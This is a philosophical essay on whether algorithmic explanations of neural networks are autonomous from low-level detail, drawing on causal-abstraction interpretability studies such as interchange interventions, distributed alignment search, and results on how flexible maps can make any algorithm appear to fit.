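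Gebharter and Eronen generalise the objection. In their model of causes at two levels, knowing the low-level state that realises a cause lets us predict the effect at least as well as knowing the high-level cause does. The predictions are equally good only if it makes no difference to the effect which low-level state realises the cause. They expect small differences to be very common in complex systems such as brains. If one brain state that realises a mental state leads to an effect with a probability of 0.7, and another with a probability of 0.69, the high-level explanation already omits something.

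Franklin-Hall argues that high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished" by Woodward's test, which judges an explanation by how many what-if questions it answers. An explanation of why a car accelerates might mention only the pedal. One that also described the parts of the engine could answer questions about what happens when the connection between pedal and speed breaks down. Similarly, the rules for a network's units imply what the network would output if the last two weights were −1, but the circuit has no variable for weights. The low-level account therefore answers more questions even when the circuit fits exactly.

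Woodward can reply to this last point that conditional irrelevance concerns a chosen outcome and a chosen set of details, and that nobody asked about changes to the weights. He can't say the same about h5, because h5 affects the answers that the circuit is meant to explain. He concedes that scientists sometimes leave out a factor because it is too small or too rare to justify the added complication, and that this choice depends partly on how much the factor would complicate the explanation, but he adds that the factor's smallness or rarity is still a fact about nature.

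This concession divides the original defence into two claims. The first is that how much the circuit leaves out is a fact about the network and its inputs, and the second is that whether to accept the omission is a decision about trade-offs. An opponent can accept both claims and still argue that the low-level explanation is better, and Woodward's standard gives no reason to reject that view.

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) defends Woodward's approach against Franklin-Hall and points to a weaker claim that is still defensible. For Woodward, an explanation can be adequate without giving the right result under every intervention. Avoiding wrong results is a further virtue by which we rank adequate explanations. The circuit can therefore explain many of the defective network's answers and still rank below an explanation that includes h5. Blanchard also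 suspects that an explanation is better for drawing only the distinctions that matter, whereas Woodward now sees no deep reason to prefer it on that ground. If Blanchard is right, leaving out irrelevant distinctions might make up for some of the circuit's errors, but this trade-off would fall short of the parity that Woodward originally claimed.

Narrowing what the circuit has to explain recovers parity for the network with a bypass, but not for the defective network. Physicists narrow their target in a similar way when they use Coulomb's law to explain the electric field around a charged wire. Any other charges nearby also affect the field, but as Woodward points out, physicists aim to explain only the part that comes from the wire. In the network with a bypass, a side unit reverses the answer when the first pair is (1,1). If we switch off that unit, what remains fits the circuit exactly.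 In the defective network, h5 enters the same sums as h1 and h2, so switching it off would repair the network rather than reveal a separate contribution that was already there.

An explanation can also combine the circuit's variables with some of the network's units. Woodward thinks that details of the brain probably matter to many psychological phenomena even when we know all the psychological variables, and that an explanation that mixes the two levels is then better than a purely psychological one. In the defective network, B1, B2 and h5 together determine every answer. This mixed explanation isn't fully autonomous, but it needs only one of the network's fourteen units besides the circuit's variables. Another network might need thousands, so the amount of detail we have to add also helps indicate how autonomous an explanation is.

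### Does running a network exhibit an explanation?

Woodward's main reply to Franklin-Hall is that we can only choose among explanations that somebody can produce. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, for example, explains when a neuron fires in terms of voltages and currents, but not how the channels in the neuron's membrane work at the molecular level. Nobody can calculate from molecular facts alone when the neuron will fire, so we need each level to answer questions that we can't answer with the other.

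This reply is weaker for a neural network, because a computer can print every step of the low-level calculation for any input. But each run shows the output for only one input, and for Woodward, an exhibited explanation lets us read off how the outcome depends on its causes. If the inputs are 0 or 1, sixteen runs of the pair-comparing network fill a table that shows this dependence. If they can be any numbers between 0 and 1, no finite table is enough, but the one-line formula for the two differences shows it instead. For a large language model, we have neither a complete table nor a short formula. A prompt of twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^94 forms, too many to tabulate. We can compute the model's response to any one prompt, which is far more than we can do for share prices using particle physics, but nobody has exhibited how its responses depend on the prompt.

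So running a network seems to give an explanation of one particular output but not of a general pattern, and Woodward designed his standard mainly for patterns. For a large network, an imperfect algorithm may therefore be the best explanation of a pattern that anyone has given. This defence depends partly on human and computational limits, and it no longer holds once somebody gives a better explanation, such as the formula for the small network.

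### How accurate is accurate enough?

If autonomy comes in degrees and has no minimum, it may seem that no evidence could count against a claim of autonomy. A defender could call any algorithm with some success "partly autonomous" and lower the degree after each new failure.

Calling an explanation partly autonomous without giving a degree conveys little, but it does rule out a degree of 0. In the sound network with uniform inputs, knowing whether x1 is 1 gives no information about the answer, so an explanation that mentioned only x1 would have a degree of 0. Woodward also accepts that a high-level theory is inadequate if conditional irrelevance does not hold even approximately. And a claim that includes a number can be false. For example, the claim that the hidden layer adds less than 0.1 bits of information about the defective network's answer is true if (1,1) makes up 1% of inputs, but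 false if all inputs are equally likely.

Robertson holds that the accuracy we need depends on our purpose. Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough to predict the path of a football or to send astronauts to the moon, but not for GPS. "Smoking causes cancer" is precise enough for health policy, but a doctor who wants to tailor treatment to one patient may need to know about genes and other illnesses. Robertson can still treat autonomy as a feature of the world because the size of the error in Newtonian mechanics doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, even though how much error is acceptable does.

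The comparison with a football makes high-level explanations look more accurate than they are for most networks. Newtonian mechanics is very slightly wrong about every football, whereas the circuit is exactly right about most inputs and completely wrong about the rest. We therefore have to decide how often, and on which inputs, we can accept a wrong answer. If a lock opened whenever the defective network answered yes, a failure rate of 1% would not make it secure, because an intruder could present (1,1) and a mismatched pair every time.

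Robertson also draws a line that doesn't require a number, based on whether a background condition can save the high-level claim. If a pigeon pecks at every shade of red except light with a wavelength of exactly 653 nanometres, we can exclude that wavelength as a background condition and still say that red causes the pecking. But Robertson thinks that no background condition could save the claim that total cholesterol causes heart disease, because HDL and LDL cholesterol have opposite effects, so we have to mention them separately.

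This contrast is less sharp than it looks. Among people with the same ratio of HDL to LDL, total cholesterol does determine the amount of each, so a suitable condition exists, but it would exclude most people. If what matters is how much we have to exclude, then the same network can fall on either side of the contrast, because (1,1) resembles the odd wavelength when it makes up 2% of matching pairs and resembles cholesterol when it makes up half of them.

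Researchers can still test whether an explanation is autonomous enough, provided they state the purpose, the output and the expected inputs before they measure the fit. If they choose the purpose afterwards, they can always pick one that the algorithm already serves.

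## Does a poor fit count only against the abstraction that was tested?

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm under a particular alignment map, so a failed test shows only that this algorithm does not fit the network under that map. The same algorithm might still fit under another map, or another algorithm might fit better. One failed test therefore can't rule out an autonomous high-level explanation of the network. How well this argument defends high-level explanation depends on whether researchers find a better abstraction, and on what that abstraction is like.

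### The right algorithm under the wrong map

A very small network shows how a correct algorithm can fail a test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network that answers yes only if its two inputs, x1 and x2, are both 1. Its two hidden units are

- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

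and it answers yes if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. Only the input (1,1) gives such a sum, 1.88.

An obvious hypothesis is that h1 stores the first input and h2 stores the second. To test it, we can run the network on (0,1) and replace h1 with its value for (1,1). If the hypothesis is right, both stored inputs are now 1 and the network should output yes. But h1 is 0.60 and h2 is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network outputs no. This is the only one of the sixteen possible swaps of h1 that fails, but it is enough to rule out an exact fit.

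But the weights only rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is x1 and the second is x2. Swapping these coordinates instead of the units gives the predicted answer every time. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier negative conclusion "spurious" because the choice of coordinates was arbitrary.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. It leaves the network and the algorithm unchanged and adjusts only the rotation, to increase the share of swaps that give the predicted result. In a test on a trained network that compares two pairs, the best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 60% when groups of units were used as the map. With a learned rotation it reached 100%, measured on the swaps used to learn the rotation. Someone who had stopped at 60% would have rejected the algorithm because of a bad map.

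A better search does not make every algorithm fit well, though. Another algorithm solves the task by storing the identity of the first object and leaving all the comparisons to the final step. The same search never raised its IIA above 55%, when guessing would give about 50%. That failure is evidence against the algorithm as well as against particular maps.

Work on BERT, an early language model from Google, shows how much an early result can mislead. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "dance" implies "move", but "not" reverses the implication, so "not move" implies "not dance". The proposed algorithm works out how the two words are related and reverses the result if the sentence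 contains "not". After preliminary trials at 36 places in the network, they ran about 7 million swaps at the most promising one. The largest set they found in which every swap succeeded contained 98 of the 2,678 examples.

They warned that this did not show failure on the rest, because they had not fully tested the other places or anything finer than whole vectors of activations. The warning was justified, since Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% in 2023 with a learned rotation in another BERT model trained on the same task. But they could also split the variable for the relation between the words almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network seems to store the two words there and not yet their relation, so even a perfect score does not always show how much of the computation has already happened.

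### Redrawing the map of the defective network

The defective equality network treats the matching pair (1,1) as a mismatch, and no change to the circuit's rules gives an exact fit as long as the map counts (0,0) and (1,1) as the same value. Suppose we group (1,1) with the unlike pairs instead. The new map still assigns h1, h2 and h5 to B1, but sets B1 to 1 only when all three are 0, which happens only for (0,0). B1 now means "both are 0" instead of "same". We also replace the first XNOR gate with a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0, and leave the other two gates alone.

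This circuit fits exactly. Later layers receive the three activations only through their sum, which is 0 for (0,0) and 1 for every other pair, so B1 captures everything they receive from these activations. In the swap where the old circuit failed, the base is (1,0,0,0) and the source begins with (1,1). The network outputs no, and so does the new circuit, because B1 = 0 and B2 = 1.

The two agree for all 256 combinations of base and source, whatever the mix of inputs. The information that the hidden layer adds to B1 and B2 falls from 0.5 bits to 0. The circuit is specified without reference to any unit or weight, and it meets Woodward's strict condition for autonomy.

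The same circuit also fits the network with a bypass if the map adds the side unit to B1's group. The side unit reverses the answer when the first pair is (1,1), which has the same effect as changing B1 from 1 to 0. So two networks with different wiring share one exact high-level model.

A redrawn map has to keep more detail if the inputs of the original network can be any numbers between 0 and 1. For any two sizes of the first difference, such as 0.4 and 0.6, some second difference, here 0.0025, leads to yes with one of them and no with the other. A map that gives each pair its own variable therefore can't merge any two sizes and still fit exactly. This rules out any finite list of values, such as "same" and "different", or "same", "slightly different" and "very different". In this case the failure counts against a whole family of abstractions, most of which nobody has tested.

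The earlier one-line formula still gives an exact model, whose variables are the sizes of the two differences. It even leaves out some detail, such as which of h1 and h2 is active. But it no longer includes the idea of sameness, which made the circuit attractive as an explanation.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

In a large network, nobody can derive the right map from a formula. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried letting the algorithm vary with the input. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, without error. Then they examined how far the addition had progressed at each of the model's twelve layers.

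They tested seven candidate algorithms, each with one intermediate variable. In three, the variable is a single number, X, Y or Z. In another three, it is the sum of two numbers, X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z. In the last, it is the total. For each candidate and each layer, they used distributed alignment search to look for the 256 directions in the layer's output that best matched the variable. Suppose the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 3 + 9 + 7. If the directions carry X + Y, swapping in their values from the source changes that sum from 6 to 12, and the network should answer 12 + 8 = 20.

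Up to layer 4, the algorithms that keep the numbers separate fitted well. By layer 11, only the total did. In the layers between, all six other candidates fitted partially. X + Y and Z did best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and so can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y. Pîslar and colleagues point out that if 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network.

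Their solution is a combined model, which divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own algorithm. For instance, it might add X and Y first if X is at most 3, add Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once if X is larger.

To find the groups, they build a graph for each algorithm, with the 1,000 possible inputs as nodes. A pair of inputs gets a weight of 1 if swaps in both directions succeed, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. For each algorithm, a greedy procedure then collects inputs into a group, starting with the best connected, as long as the average weight stays at or above a chosen threshold, such as 95%. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. They assign inputs that no algorithm fits to the trivial model, whose variable is the total.

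This gives two measures of a combined model. Its faithfulness is its IIA. Its strength is the share of inputs for which it says something about the steps in between:

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

At layer 7, combined models were stronger than single algorithms when the threshold was between 90% and 100%. At 80% the advantage disappeared.

The second task used 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". They differ in the truth values of X and Y, in whether the connective is "and" or "or", and in which of three places contain a "not". When Pîslar and colleagues required every swap at layer 10 to succeed, the single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs. One combined model covered 75% and another covered 88%. For some inputs, the second model tracks whether a "not" stands directly before X, and for others it tracks the value of X after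 both the inner and outer "not" are applied. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, the single algorithms covered every input, so combining them added nothing.

### Is the trade-off a fact about the network?

In both tasks, the more faithful an algorithm had to be, the fewer inputs it could explain. We can work out this trade-off by hand for the defective network, using the original circuit and map. A swap of B1 fails only if the source input begins with (1,1), as four of the sixteen inputs do. If we include only the other twelve, every swap succeeds, and each further input we add lowers the score.

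| Inputs covered by the original circuit | Strength | Swaps of B1 that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 75% | 100% |
| 13 of 16 | 81% | 92% |
| 14 of 16 | 88% | 86% |
| 15 of 16 | 94% | 80% |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 75% |

But the circuit with the NOR gate covers all sixteen inputs without failure. The trade-off in the table is therefore specific to the original circuit, and a better candidate avoids it. The same could be true of GPT-2 Small. Pîslar and colleagues found the best result among their candidates at each threshold, but a candidate they didn't consider might do better.

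A combined model of the defective network would also score 100% on both measures. It could keep the original circuit for the twelve good inputs and use a circuit in which B1 is always 0 for the four that begin with (1,1). Yet it would explain less than the circuit with the NOR gate. The procedure scores only swaps between inputs in the same group, here 160 of the 256 swaps. The combined model makes no prediction about swaps from a source that begins with (1,1) into one of the other twelve inputs, which are the swaps that exposed the fault.

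### Finding the inputs on which an algorithm works

Geiger, Lu and colleagues had already looked for favourable groups of inputs in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They sampled 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". They proposed fourteen variables, each holding the logical relation between two corresponding phrases, and tested them one at a time. For each, they looked for the largest set of examples in which all swaps succeeded. The set also had to include at least one swap that should change the answer, so that a set of swaps with no effect wouldn't count.

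Geiger and colleagues compared BERT, which got 88% of the test questions right, with a simpler network that got 46% right. BERT had sizeable sets for almost every variable, and the simpler network's sets were much smaller. They claimed only that their analysis held within these sets. Pîslar and colleagues later judged the method too rigid, because a single failed swap was enough to break up a set.

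Li and colleagues relax this standard with their 98% threshold. After finding the groups, they also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds using only information already in the algorithm, we can state the exceptions in high-level terms. If it needs the network's activations, the exceptions may be low-level.

The algorithm tested on Gemma-2-2B's retrieval from a list uses only the position of the group that the question is about. A classifier given only this position learned to accept the first three positions and the last. On the new inputs it accepted, 90% of swaps succeeded, and 81% of pairs succeeded in both directions, compared with 24% of pairs overall. With a classifier that used features extracted from the network's activations, the figures rose to 98% of swaps and 97% of pairs. So the algorithm's own variable accounts for much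 of where swaps succeed or fail, but something else in the network also matters.

The groups can also lead to a better algorithm. For the task of evaluating "(P and Q) or R", Li and colleagues began with the final answer as the only variable, which fitted one site imperfectly. The inputs fell into two groups, and swaps succeeded within each group but mostly failed between them. "P and Q" was false in one group and true in the other, so the researchers made it a separate variable and found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the network. An earlier site matched "P and Q" less well and again divided the inputs into two groups. P was false throughout one of them, which suggested separating P from Q.

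Two rounds of this recovered the whole formula. They also showed that the network computes "(P and Q) or R" rather than the logically equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)". This is the best experimental support for the view that a poor fit counts only against the tested abstraction, because an imperfect score led to a more accurate high-level model without any low-level correction. But the experiment used a toy task with a known formula, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested one-variable hypotheses.

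In their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier reproduced the division into English-speaking, Spanish-speaking and other cities with 90% accuracy, but here the division did not help them find a better variable for language.

### What would count against every abstraction?

Some high-level model of a network will always fit perfectly. In GPT-2 Small, the model whose variable is the total had an IIA of 100% at every layer. This result implies only that 256 directions are enough to carry whatever determines the answer, and Pîslar and colleagues say that this model leaves the network a black box. A defender of high-level explanation therefore can't answer the opponent just by pointing to a perfect fit. The model that fits must also describe at least some of the steps between input and output.

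Dividing the inputs finely enough has a similar result. If every input had its own algorithm, no swaps between different inputs would remain to test, and the combined model would be a list of inputs and answers. Fodor warned that splitting kinds in this way loses the generalisation. We can guard against this by requiring a short rule for which algorithm applies, and by testing the rule on inputs not used to form the groups. The position rule for Gemma-2-2B passes both checks reasonably well. The procedure for combined models returns only lists of inputs. In the logic task those lists cover all the inputs, but without a rule, a combined model for 88% of 64 expressions may be partly a list of cases.

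A defender might also keep appealing to algorithms that nobody has tested. There are endlessly many of these because, as Pîslar and colleagues note, one can always add useless steps to an algorithm that works. Failures are still evidence, though. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a network has a good high-level model. If a search would find a good model 80% of the time when there is one, and never gives false positives, then a failed search lowers that probability to about 17%. If the search would succeed only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%.

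By this standard, the 2020 search in BERT was weak evidence, because it thoroughly tested only one place in the network. The failure of the algorithm that stores the first object is much stronger evidence against that algorithm, because the search used learned rotations at three layers and found a perfect fit for a rival algorithm. The partial fits in GPT-2 Small fall between these. They make it unlikely that the middle layers add the numbers in one fixed order for all inputs. But the seven candidates omit other possible algorithms, such as one that adds the units and the tens separately, so we can learn little from the experiment about high-level models in general.

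Repeated failures can count against the general claim only if researchers say in advance which algorithms and maps they consider reasonable. If any map is allowed, they can make nearly any algorithm fit nearly any network, so a failure with one map would never rule out success with another.

### When the less accurate algorithm explains more

The circuit with the NOR gate predicts everything that the defective network does with inputs of 0 and 1. But in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues give a reason to hesitate before discarding the original circuit. We may need the simple algorithm, which the network only nearly implements, to say that part of the network has made a mistake.

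On their account, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part could misrepresent the property. Under the original map, h1, h2 and h5 together represent whether the first pair matches. Given (1,1), they have the same effect on later layers as they do for a mismatched pair. We can say that they misrepresent the pair as different and that this is why the answer is wrong. Under the new map, the same units represent whether both inputs are 0, and they do so correctly for every input. A researcher can still make them misrepresent this with a swap, but it never happens without one.

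Someone who accepts only the exact circuit can still call the network's answer wrong, because the task determines which answers are correct. But the two circuits explain the error differently. In the original circuit, the hidden units are match detectors that get one case wrong, whereas in the exact circuit they correctly detect something other than a match, which isn't what the task requires.

Geiger and colleagues also appeal to correction by a larger system and to the predictive value of simple algorithms, but neither reason clearly applies to the defective network. The network is not part of a larger system, and "both are 0" is no more complicated than "same".

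Testing the network on new inputs does not settle the choice between the two circuits either. If we give it (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), all its hidden units are 0 and it answers yes, as the original circuit predicts. If we give it (2, 2, 0, 0), h5 is 3 and it answers no, as the exact circuit predicts. The exact circuit fits all sixteen original inputs perfectly but is not reliable on new ones.

The simple algorithm is easier to defend as an explanation when there are many objects and few errors. Suppose a network compares any two of a thousand shapes and goes wrong only when both are a particular star. The exact variable would be "same, unless both are this star". Plain "same" is shorter, and it is a better guess about a shape that nobody has tried. Further training could also provide evidence for the simple algorithm. If training on a few more examples with stars fixed the error, the algorithm would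 have predicted what the network was about to learn. Geiger and colleagues think we usually want this kind of prediction, among other things, from an explanation.

The choice involves a trade-off for a defender of autonomy. If a hidden variable gets its meaning from its causal role, as Geiger and colleagues largely assume, a variable that fits exactly never misrepresents anything in ordinary operation. To say that the hidden units mistook two stars for different shapes, the defender has to keep the simple algorithm and accept an exception that they cannot explain in terms of "same" and "different".

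## If some map can always be made to fit, what does a good fit show?

In the defective network, a new alignment map turned a poor fit into an exact one. But if researchers can redraw the map after every failure, they may be able to make any algorithm fit any network, and we would then learn nothing from a good fit.

Hilary Putnam raised an older form of this worry in 1988. He argued that if we may label an object's physical states however we like, even a rock carries out every computation of a certain kind. A common reply is that the rock would not have done what the program requires if its state had been different. Causal abstraction tests this condition through interventions, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that these tests do not protect it from Putnam's argument if the map can be anything at all.

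### How to fit any algorithm to almost any network

Their theorem covers every algorithm that solves a task and every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, like all finite strings of text or all images of a given size.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
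- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task on ordinary runs.

Under these conditions, some map makes the algorithm fit exactly for all swaps whose inserted values come from runs on real inputs. Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are reasonable. They prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, when the weights are random real numbers. The third can fail in models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice.

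A task with only four inputs can illustrate the trick the proof relies on. The map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. Let it give input 1 the coordinates (1,1), input 2 (2,2), and so on. Either coordinate alone now identifies the input, so we can read the value of any high-level variable from it. If we swap the first coordinate from input 3 into a run on input 2, we get (3,2), which no input produces. To continue the run, we need to turn (3,2) back into activations, and nothing so far determines which ones. So we look up what the algorithm would answer after this swap, and assign (3,2) to some activations that make the network give that answer.

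The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. They form a continuous range, because a small enough change in the activations leaves the answer unchanged. The mixed combinations can be listed one by one, so each can have its own activations and the map stays reversible. For a task with sixteen inputs and one variable, the map would contain 240 of these entries, all copied from the algorithm, and the swaps would succeed because the map already contained their results.

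The conditions exclude some networks, including the sound pair-comparing network with inputs of 0 and 1. Its first hidden layer has the same activations for (0,0) and (1,1), which violates the second condition. No map can make this network fit an algorithm that stores x1 in that layer and does all the comparing later. If we swap the stored value from (1,1,0,0) into a run on (0,0,0,0), the algorithm compares a 1 with a 0 and outputs no. But the two inputs have identical activations in this layer, so the swap changes nothing in the network, which still outputs yes.

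### Which maps can researchers actually learn?

The theorem proves only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity to test whether one could be found in practice. The simplest maps assigned individual units to variables, the linear ones rotated the activation space, as distributed alignment search does, and the non-linear ones were small reversible neural networks.

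The first experiment used the pair-comparing task, with lists of four numbers as the objects and a network with three layers of sixteen units. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that makes both comparisons fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was almost perfect in every layer. Someone who had used only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer contained the comparisons. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

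The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Ana and Tom are in the park and Tom throws the ball, the model should name Ana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records the order of the names. Models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn this task, while those with 160 million and 410 million do. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly.

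The theorem's fifth condition fails for these untrained models because they can't do the task. But the proof needs that condition only for runs that a swap leaves unchanged. For all other runs, the map can supply the right answer.

Some maps proved hard to learn. The algorithm that stores the first object had an IIA of about 50%, no better than guessing, even with non-linear maps. Its IIA on the training swaps passed 99% when there were only 1,000 of them, but did not exceed 55% when there were 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the activations still contained the information. They concluded that their map probably lacked the capacity to use it.

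Their measurements suggest why the map was so hard to learn. In the inputs themselves, the closest pairs that agreed on both comparisons were about twice as close as the closest pairs that did not. In the first layer they were about 19 times as close, and in the third about 45 times. The network had nearly erased distinctions that it didn't need, but the algorithm that stores the first object depends on them. So although the theorem implies that some map would work, the difficulty of learning one still counts against this algorithm as an account of what the network does.

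The maps for the language models also failed, with low IIA when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. The maps had learned something about particular names rather than about word order in general.

### Many explanations for one network

Even without exotic maps, a network may have more than one explanation that passes the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several subnetworks that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single subnetwork. Several algorithms could also align with one network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of the network's activation space.

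Some of this variety is harmless. The sound pair-comparing network fits the XNOR circuit exactly, and it also fits a circuit that first computes whether each pair *differs* and then compares the results. The two circuits use opposite labels for the same states. Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance holds for both sets of variables, and it does not require the variables to be unique.

Having several explanations that fit is a problem when they disagree about the steps. Suppose that one algorithm adds X and Y first, another adds Y and Z first, and each fits a network perfectly under its own map. Both might have variables that make the network's other details irrelevant to the sum. But a researcher who had tested only one algorithm would have no grounds to say that the network adds in that order rather than the other.

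### Success through pathways the network does not use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps, not just very flexible ones, can produce misleading fits. The paper starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. We add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

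To see how a swap can go wrong, suppose the model has another direction in its activation space that controls the verb, with values above 0 giving a plural. In sentences about one man or one woman, let this value be −0.5. We choose a map with a coordinate that runs diagonally between the gender neuron and the verb direction, and swap this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. The gender values differ by 2, so the swap adds 1 to each direction. The verb value rises to 0.5, and the verb becomes plural. It looks as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", although it never does.

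Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It links a direction that separates the inputs into two classes with another that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2·δ_disc).

The map multiplies differences along the separating direction by some factor and turns them into movement along the steering direction. The factor must be large enough that the difference between the two classes, which is at least 2·δ_disc, moves even the most distant state, at ε_max, past the steering threshold δ_steer on the other side. It must also be small enough that differences within a class, which can be as large as ε_spread, don't move a state across the gap ε_gap between that state and the threshold. If the inequality holds, some factor meets both requirements. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations,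 under stricter conditions.

In experiments on Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a free linear transformation of just two coordinates was enough to make the gender of the subject control the number of the verb. This should not convince anyone that the model normally works this way, because the supposed algorithm wrongly predicts that it would write "the woman are" in ordinary sentences.

Their experiment with addition is more worrying. An established benchmark tests the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, while 18 + 11 doesn't. If we copy "no carry" from the second sum into the first, the answer should become 81. Rotations could not reliably produce this result in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

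Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional space they had found with the map. Accuracy on addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average. With random digits, 45% of sums involve a carry in the last digit, so removing a variable the model needed should have lowered accuracy far more. They could also link the same carry signal to changes in the answer other than ten, which makes little sense for a real carry variable.

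This evidence is strong but not conclusive. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes compensate for a missing component. The model might also still represent the carry non-linearly. In addition, their definition of a parasite requires the two directions to be causally independent, a notion they leave partly informal. This independence is obvious from English grammar for gender and verb number, but researchers could reasonably disagree about it in a less familiar task.

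### A test on systems with known explanations

Nobody knows the right explanation of a trained network in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a measure of fit is reliable. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, avoided this by collecting ten systems with agreed explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a microprocessor. They made invalid versions of the explanations and tested more than thirty measures to see whether they could separate the valid explanations from the invalid ones.

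Measures that compared only outputs, statistics or stored information did badly. Interventions helped, but in six experiments with carefully planted faults, IIA detected only two.

A bad abstraction can have perfect IIA because IIA compares only outputs and doesn't test whether units outside the map matter. Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error, which averages the disagreement between the two models over many interventions and also disturbs the unmapped units with random values. It detected all six faults. Without the disturbances, it missed two of them, a hidden common cause and a leak from an unmapped variable.

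We can build a fault of this kind into the sound pair-comparing network by adding a unit

s = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

that reverses the answer whenever it is above 0. If all inputs are 0 or 1, s is always 0, and so every swap succeeds and the IIA is 100%. Disturbing s would reveal the fault immediately. A defender of the circuit could object that no permitted input activates s, so the test puts the network into a state that the circuit was never meant to cover. This is a fair reply as long as the inputs stay the same. But if somebody enters a first pair of (2,2), s becomes 2 and the circuit fails.

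The new measure also has limits. Only two of the benchmark's systems have unmapped variables, so the disturbances make no difference for the rest. In one experiment, the disturbances pushed a valid abstraction into abnormal states and made it look worse. Méloux and colleagues say that their measure evaluates whatever map it is given, so it can't by itself exclude a map contrived to pass.

### What a score is evidence of

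A score such as "95% IIA" is incomplete without the class of maps that the researchers searched. Adding maps to that class can never lower the best possible score, so a high score is stronger evidence for an abstraction when researchers allowed only a few simple maps. If they allowed many maps and searched them well, a low score is stronger evidence against it.

The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested began to learn the task with the two names after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began, so we can't use that score to tell whether the model had learned anything. The linear map's IIA, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

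A low score can't refute autonomy while better maps may exist. If the same maps would also fit an untrained network, a high score can't establish autonomy either.

I think the defender gains nothing by appealing to the theorem itself. The defender could argue that if every suitable network has an exact abstraction, no such network ever needs a low-level correction, so the argument against autonomy seems to lose its second premise. But constructing the map in the proof requires choosing suitable activations for each mixed combination, which takes detailed knowledge of the network. The predictions no longer mention low-level details only because the definitions of the variables contain them. An explanation is supposed to be autonomous once its variables are fixed, but here fixing the variables takes as much low-level information as the corrections would have.

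This suggests judging a fit by the complexity of the map as well as by its accuracy. In the Pythia experiment, only the more complex non-linear maps fitted the untrained model perfectly, but maps with one or two layers were enough later in training. So the size of the smallest map that works gives us some information that the score alone doesn't. However, Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Researchers who trained classifiers to read information from networks faced the same problem years earlier and never agreed on a solution.

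### Should researchers allow only linear maps?

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem about arbitrary algorithms then no longer applies, and the results for Pythia suggest that scores from linear maps reflect what a model has learned. Linear maps are also easy to describe, so they can hide little of a lookup table of answers.

But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models represented the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. If a network stores a variable in a curved shape, a linear search may miss it and give a good algorithm a bad score. A researcher also can't use a linear search to find out how a network stores information, because the search already assumes that the storage is linear.

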